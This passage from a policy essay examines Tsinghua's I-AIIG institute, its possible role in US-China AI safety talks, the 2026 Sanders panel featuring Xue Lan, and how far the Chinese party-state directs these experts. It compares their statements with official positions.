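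There is no public sign that anyone from I-AIIG took part. China Daily names only one Chinese participant, He Lifeng. A background role remains possible, because such a short official account would leave out advisers, and academics could have written briefing papers without traveling to New York. The choice of He fits Sheehan's advice, and it put economic officials in charge of the talks. If the institute's leaders had access to the talks, it may have been through the NDRC, He's former agency, which Sheehan was told oversees CnAISDA.

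The results can also be compared with what Tsinghua's experts had asked for. In May, Xiao called for technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety and for ways to communicate about AI incidents. On September 3, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) added that the relevant agencies could take a practical first step by naming emergency contact points. In November, before Trump flew to Shenzhen to meet Xi again, Bessent said the superintelligence dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

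These are close matches, and they came in the right order, but other people were proposing the same things. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommended exchanges on evaluation methods and incident reporting in the same week in May as Xiao, and Sheehan himself leaned toward a dialogue on the best ways to test models. Xiao also wrote in September that Beijing had not published a clear agenda, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. If she was right, the ideas may well have come from Washington. American participants in unofficial talks could have carried some of them to Washington, but there is no public record of this.

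After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Sun, Xiao's colleague at CISS, had also suggested building on that agreement, but by bringing in more nuclear powers and working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. The new commitment therefore matches his general approach better than his specific proposals.

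Talks like these now need more than good relations between experts. In an October 2026 article, Xue argued that global AI governance had moved that year from forming a consensus to building institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless each side in the US-China dialogue has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next steps, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". I-AIIG does not test models and cannot authorize anything, so at most it can advise the agencies that do.

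Xiao also sees a problem with that advisory role, an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries in which companies, universities and safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments make the decisions. She calls for "more systematic channels" between these experts and governments. Since Xiao is a vice dean of I-AIIG, her call suggests that even well-connected Tsinghua scholars lack a regular way to get their advice to the officials who need it.

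## The view that it speaks for the Chinese state

Some foreigners are drawn to I-AIIG's leaders because of their good connections in Beijing, while others are suspicious of them for the same reason. In the United States, this suspicion was clearest in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan to speak at a Capitol Hill panel on the dangers of AI.

### The Capitol Hill panel

The panel took place on April 29. The other speakers were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on Xue's expert committee. Xue and Zeng joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

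Before the event began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on X that Tsinghua had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", according to Fox News. He added that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, and that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them.

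Only Sobolik treated the guests as if they were the Communist Party. Harrigan's complaint was about Tsinghua and Chinese policy. Bessent's complaint would apply equally to a British professor, and five months later he held talks with a Chinese vice premier that covered AI.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a reasonable defense of talking to China, but it would apply equally to government envoys, so it doesn't address how freely the two guests could speak.

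Press descriptions of the two men varied widely. Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials". Joe Grogan, a former adviser to Trump, called them "top Chinese AI officials" and "representatives from our greatest adversary" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* called them "CCP-backed academics", and Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* described them as "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described Xue simply as a Tsinghua professor. None of these articles mentions I-AIIG.

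Judging by the posts he is known to hold, Xue is a government adviser, not an official. He is a university dean, and his committee only gives advice. He is also a counsellor of the State Council, which the critical articles overlook. That post puts him closer to the government than the committee does, but Singer and colleagues describe him even in that role as an external adviser. Calling him only a "professor" leaves out his advisory work, so Broadband Breakfast did better by also mentioning his committee post. Bernie Sanders's Senate office was also imprecise when it promised "leading AI scientists" in *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, because Xue studies public policy.

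The Washington Free Beacon also connected the panel to Chinese state media coverage criticizing American data centers, but neither Xue nor Zeng brought up data centers in the remarks transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology policy, thinks Chinese outlets are probably exploiting arguments Americans were already having, according to Domino Theory.

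### Party control at Tsinghua

The critics have a stronger case than these labels suggest, partly because the party has the final say on who runs the university. Kaiser (2026), in *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities*, used party and legal documents, a survey and interviews with 25 scholars to study how the party manages academics. Every state-funded university has a president and a party secretary, and the secretary is usually more powerful. At 31 universities, including Tsinghua, the party's Central Committee has the final say on both appointments. The university's party committee appoints the deans, who would normally include Xue.

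Party control of universities has tightened in recent years. Party rules issued in 2021 require university party committees to decide "all major issues", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Ruling Party Takes More Direct Control of Colleges, Universities*. Times Higher Education's *Party strengthens control of Chinese university administration* (2024) reported that Tsinghua announced in late 2023 that it was merging its party committee office with the president's office. Academics must also meet ethical standards that include support for the party's leadership. Kaiser writes that these standards now come first in annual assessments and that failing them can block a promotion. The pressure has been greater in the social sciences, which include I-AIIG's work, than in science and engineering.

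A senior academic can lose a post quickly, as Zhao Dingxin did at Zhejiang University. In March 2024, the university's party committee removed him as director of the sociology department. The secretary of the department's party branch then announced a new working group without him, and he resigned. The dispute seems to have been about research output and a disappointing government rating rather than politics, and Zhao still runs another institute at the university. But a dean who openly contradicted Beijing would have to expect at least as much trouble.

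Nobody would need to tell a dean in Xue's position what to say. One contributor to ChinaFile's *What Will Newly Increased Party Control Mean for China’s Universities?* relays the legal scholar Tong Zhiwei's view that professors and editors often censor themselves more than the rules require. Xue also has reason to be cautious because a ministry set up the committee that gives him much of his public standing.

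Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies how the party uses media and language, argued in July 2025 that the party's goals for AI place "serious constraints" on Chinese companies and scientists, and that "AI safety" often means something different in China. His main example was a set of CAC standards on generative AI, which list 31 safety risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to the state. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed China's voluntary safety commitments helped with the standards.

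Most of Colville's evidence is about companies, and he names no scientist whom the authorities silenced. But one of Xue's answers on the panel fits Colville's argument quite well. When Sanders asked about children and social media, Xue said China had regulations to keep online information safe for children and for society, and newer ones to make it accurate. He didn't mention that Chinese content rules also suppress political speech. An American audience could easily have thought these were ordinary consumer protections.

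Party control can explain only so much. In the ChinaFile discussion, Daniel Bell, a former dean at Shandong University, expected the merger of offices to change little. In his faculty, a committee of 14 professors decided on hiring and promotion, and the party secretaries rarely got involved. But he said censorship had become worse, especially for work published in Chinese. Kaiser argues that the party deliberately leaves academics enough room to do excellent research because it wants the results. Fox News and Stoll both called Tsinghua "CCP-funded", which is also misleading because a significant share of the university's income comes from sources other than the state.

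### Supervision, advice and direction

The critics tend to conflate three claims: that the state supervises I-AIIG, that Xue advises the state, and that the state directs what he and his colleagues say. The evidence for each is very different.

I-AIIG almost certainly works under official supervision. The party chooses the leaders of its university, and the institute's stated aims include supporting Chinese diplomacy on AI. But the same system covers every state-funded university in China, so it would also count against a Chinese physicist or historian. Supervision also doesn't show how closely anyone reads I-AIIG's work. Claims about Tsinghua as a whole are even less informative. For instance, the Washington Free Beacon says the university does research for the Chinese military, but gives no sign that I-AIIG is involved.

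Xue also clearly advises the state, since his committee and State Council posts exist for that purpose. He may do more than advise. He told Sanders's panel that "we organized" a group of Chinese AI companies at the 2025 Shanghai conference, but didn't explain who "we" were. The companies then signed updated safety commitments. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026), the institute's version of his answers, omits the phrase and reports only that the companies signed.

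Direction by the state is much harder to establish. Good evidence would be an instruction to Xue, a text that officials had approved in advance, or a sudden change of opinion after a change in policy. The critics of the Sanders panel offered none of these. They inferred direction from his employer and his committee, which show only that he has reasons to be careful. His posts would also allow him to advise the government as well as relay its message.

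### The case that the concern is real

Singer and colleagues read the same people differently. They write that the experts behind CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, and they point to what these experts have signed. Xue signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The *Science* article he co-authored warns of "an irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. Zeng signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

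MIRI takes a similar view in its July 2026 memo, which collects statements by Chinese leaders and experts as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The memo lists Xue's comments to Sanders alongside speeches by Xi and Premier Li Qiang. MIRI makes the same mistake as the critics but reaches the opposite conclusion. If Xue speaks for himself, his comments are weak evidence of what Beijing wants. The quotation MIRI chose is also rather mild. Xue said that international efforts on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", which a Chinese diplomat could easily have said.

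A person can be sincere and still be under state control. Xue may truly worry about humans losing control of AI and still avoid subjects that would get him into trouble.

### Comparing their statements with the official line

If the state directed these experts closely, they should rarely go beyond the official position. Their agreement with officials is weaker evidence about whether the state directs them, because officials may have taken some ideas from them. The table compares statements by Xue and Fu Ying with those of Chinese leaders. Most of Xue's statements come from a July 2026 interview in *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology.

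| Subject | Xue or Fu | Chinese leaders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xue, July 2026: humanity must keep ultimate control of AI (Pekingnology) | Xi, July 2026: AI must always be under human control (MIRI) | Match |
| Loss of control | Xue, July 2026: the most concerning of three kinds of risk (Pekingnology) | Xi, July 2026: measures to prevent it need constant refinement (MIRI) | Xue goes further |
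| AI that improves itself without human engineers | Xue, July 2026: "a stage that must be avoided" (Pekingnology) | No similar statement in the memo's collection (MIRI) | Xue goes further |
| Superintelligence | Zeng, April 2026: Xue was among the backers of a statement on stopping it (Pekingnology) | No call for a halt in the memo's collection (MIRI) | Xue departs |
| International rivalry | Xue, April 2026: it is inaccurate to say the US and China are in an AI race (Pekingnology) | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, January 2025: countries must not continue "reckless competition" (MIRI) | Similar message, though Ding accepts that countries are competing |
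| Open-source AI | Fu, February 2025: beneficial "despite its risks" | Xi, July 2026: renewed commitment to open source (DigiChina) | Match |

Xue was not repeating Xi when he first warned about loss of control. He signed the *Science* article in 2024, and according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum, Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically came in July 2026. Still, the subject was already politically safe to raise by 2024. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse".

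The clearest departure from government policy is on superintelligence. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's worries about whether advanced AI will do what people intend, so a call to stop building superintelligence probably goes well beyond that policy. But the evidence is Zeng's description of a statement that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed, and Xue didn't repeat the call in his own answers. Critics could also reply that a halt would suit Beijing while American companies are ahead. Stoll reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense contractor Palantir, accused China of using the American left in this way.

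Xue also adjusts his message to his audience. In Washington, he said China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems" and talked about interests China and the United States share. In *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, he praised Xi's "vision and foresight", said no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and saw little reason to expect more from the United States. But he also told the paper that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause AI development. Since the editors printed that remark, it is better evidence that the party tolerates such talk than that Xue was defying anyone.

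Fu comes closer to the critics' description. She defended open-source AI on a panel with Yoshua Bengio in Paris in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek had impressed the world with an open model. She said that open source gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Bengio objected that it also helped criminals. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she presents support for open source as the opinion of Chinese academics and companies. But on most other subjects, she explains what "China" thinks, lists the government's initiatives, and blames American efforts to block Chinese technology for spoiling cooperation.

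Fu was a diplomat for most of her career, and she was speaking like one. She was also promoting CnAISDA, and AI Frontiers describes her as its main public spokesperson. Her remarks are therefore better evidence about CnAISDA than about I-AIIG.

Open source may eventually provide a better test than any of these comparisons. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. If it does, and Fu then reverses position and argues that open source is too dangerous, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now that the state directs Fu's position.
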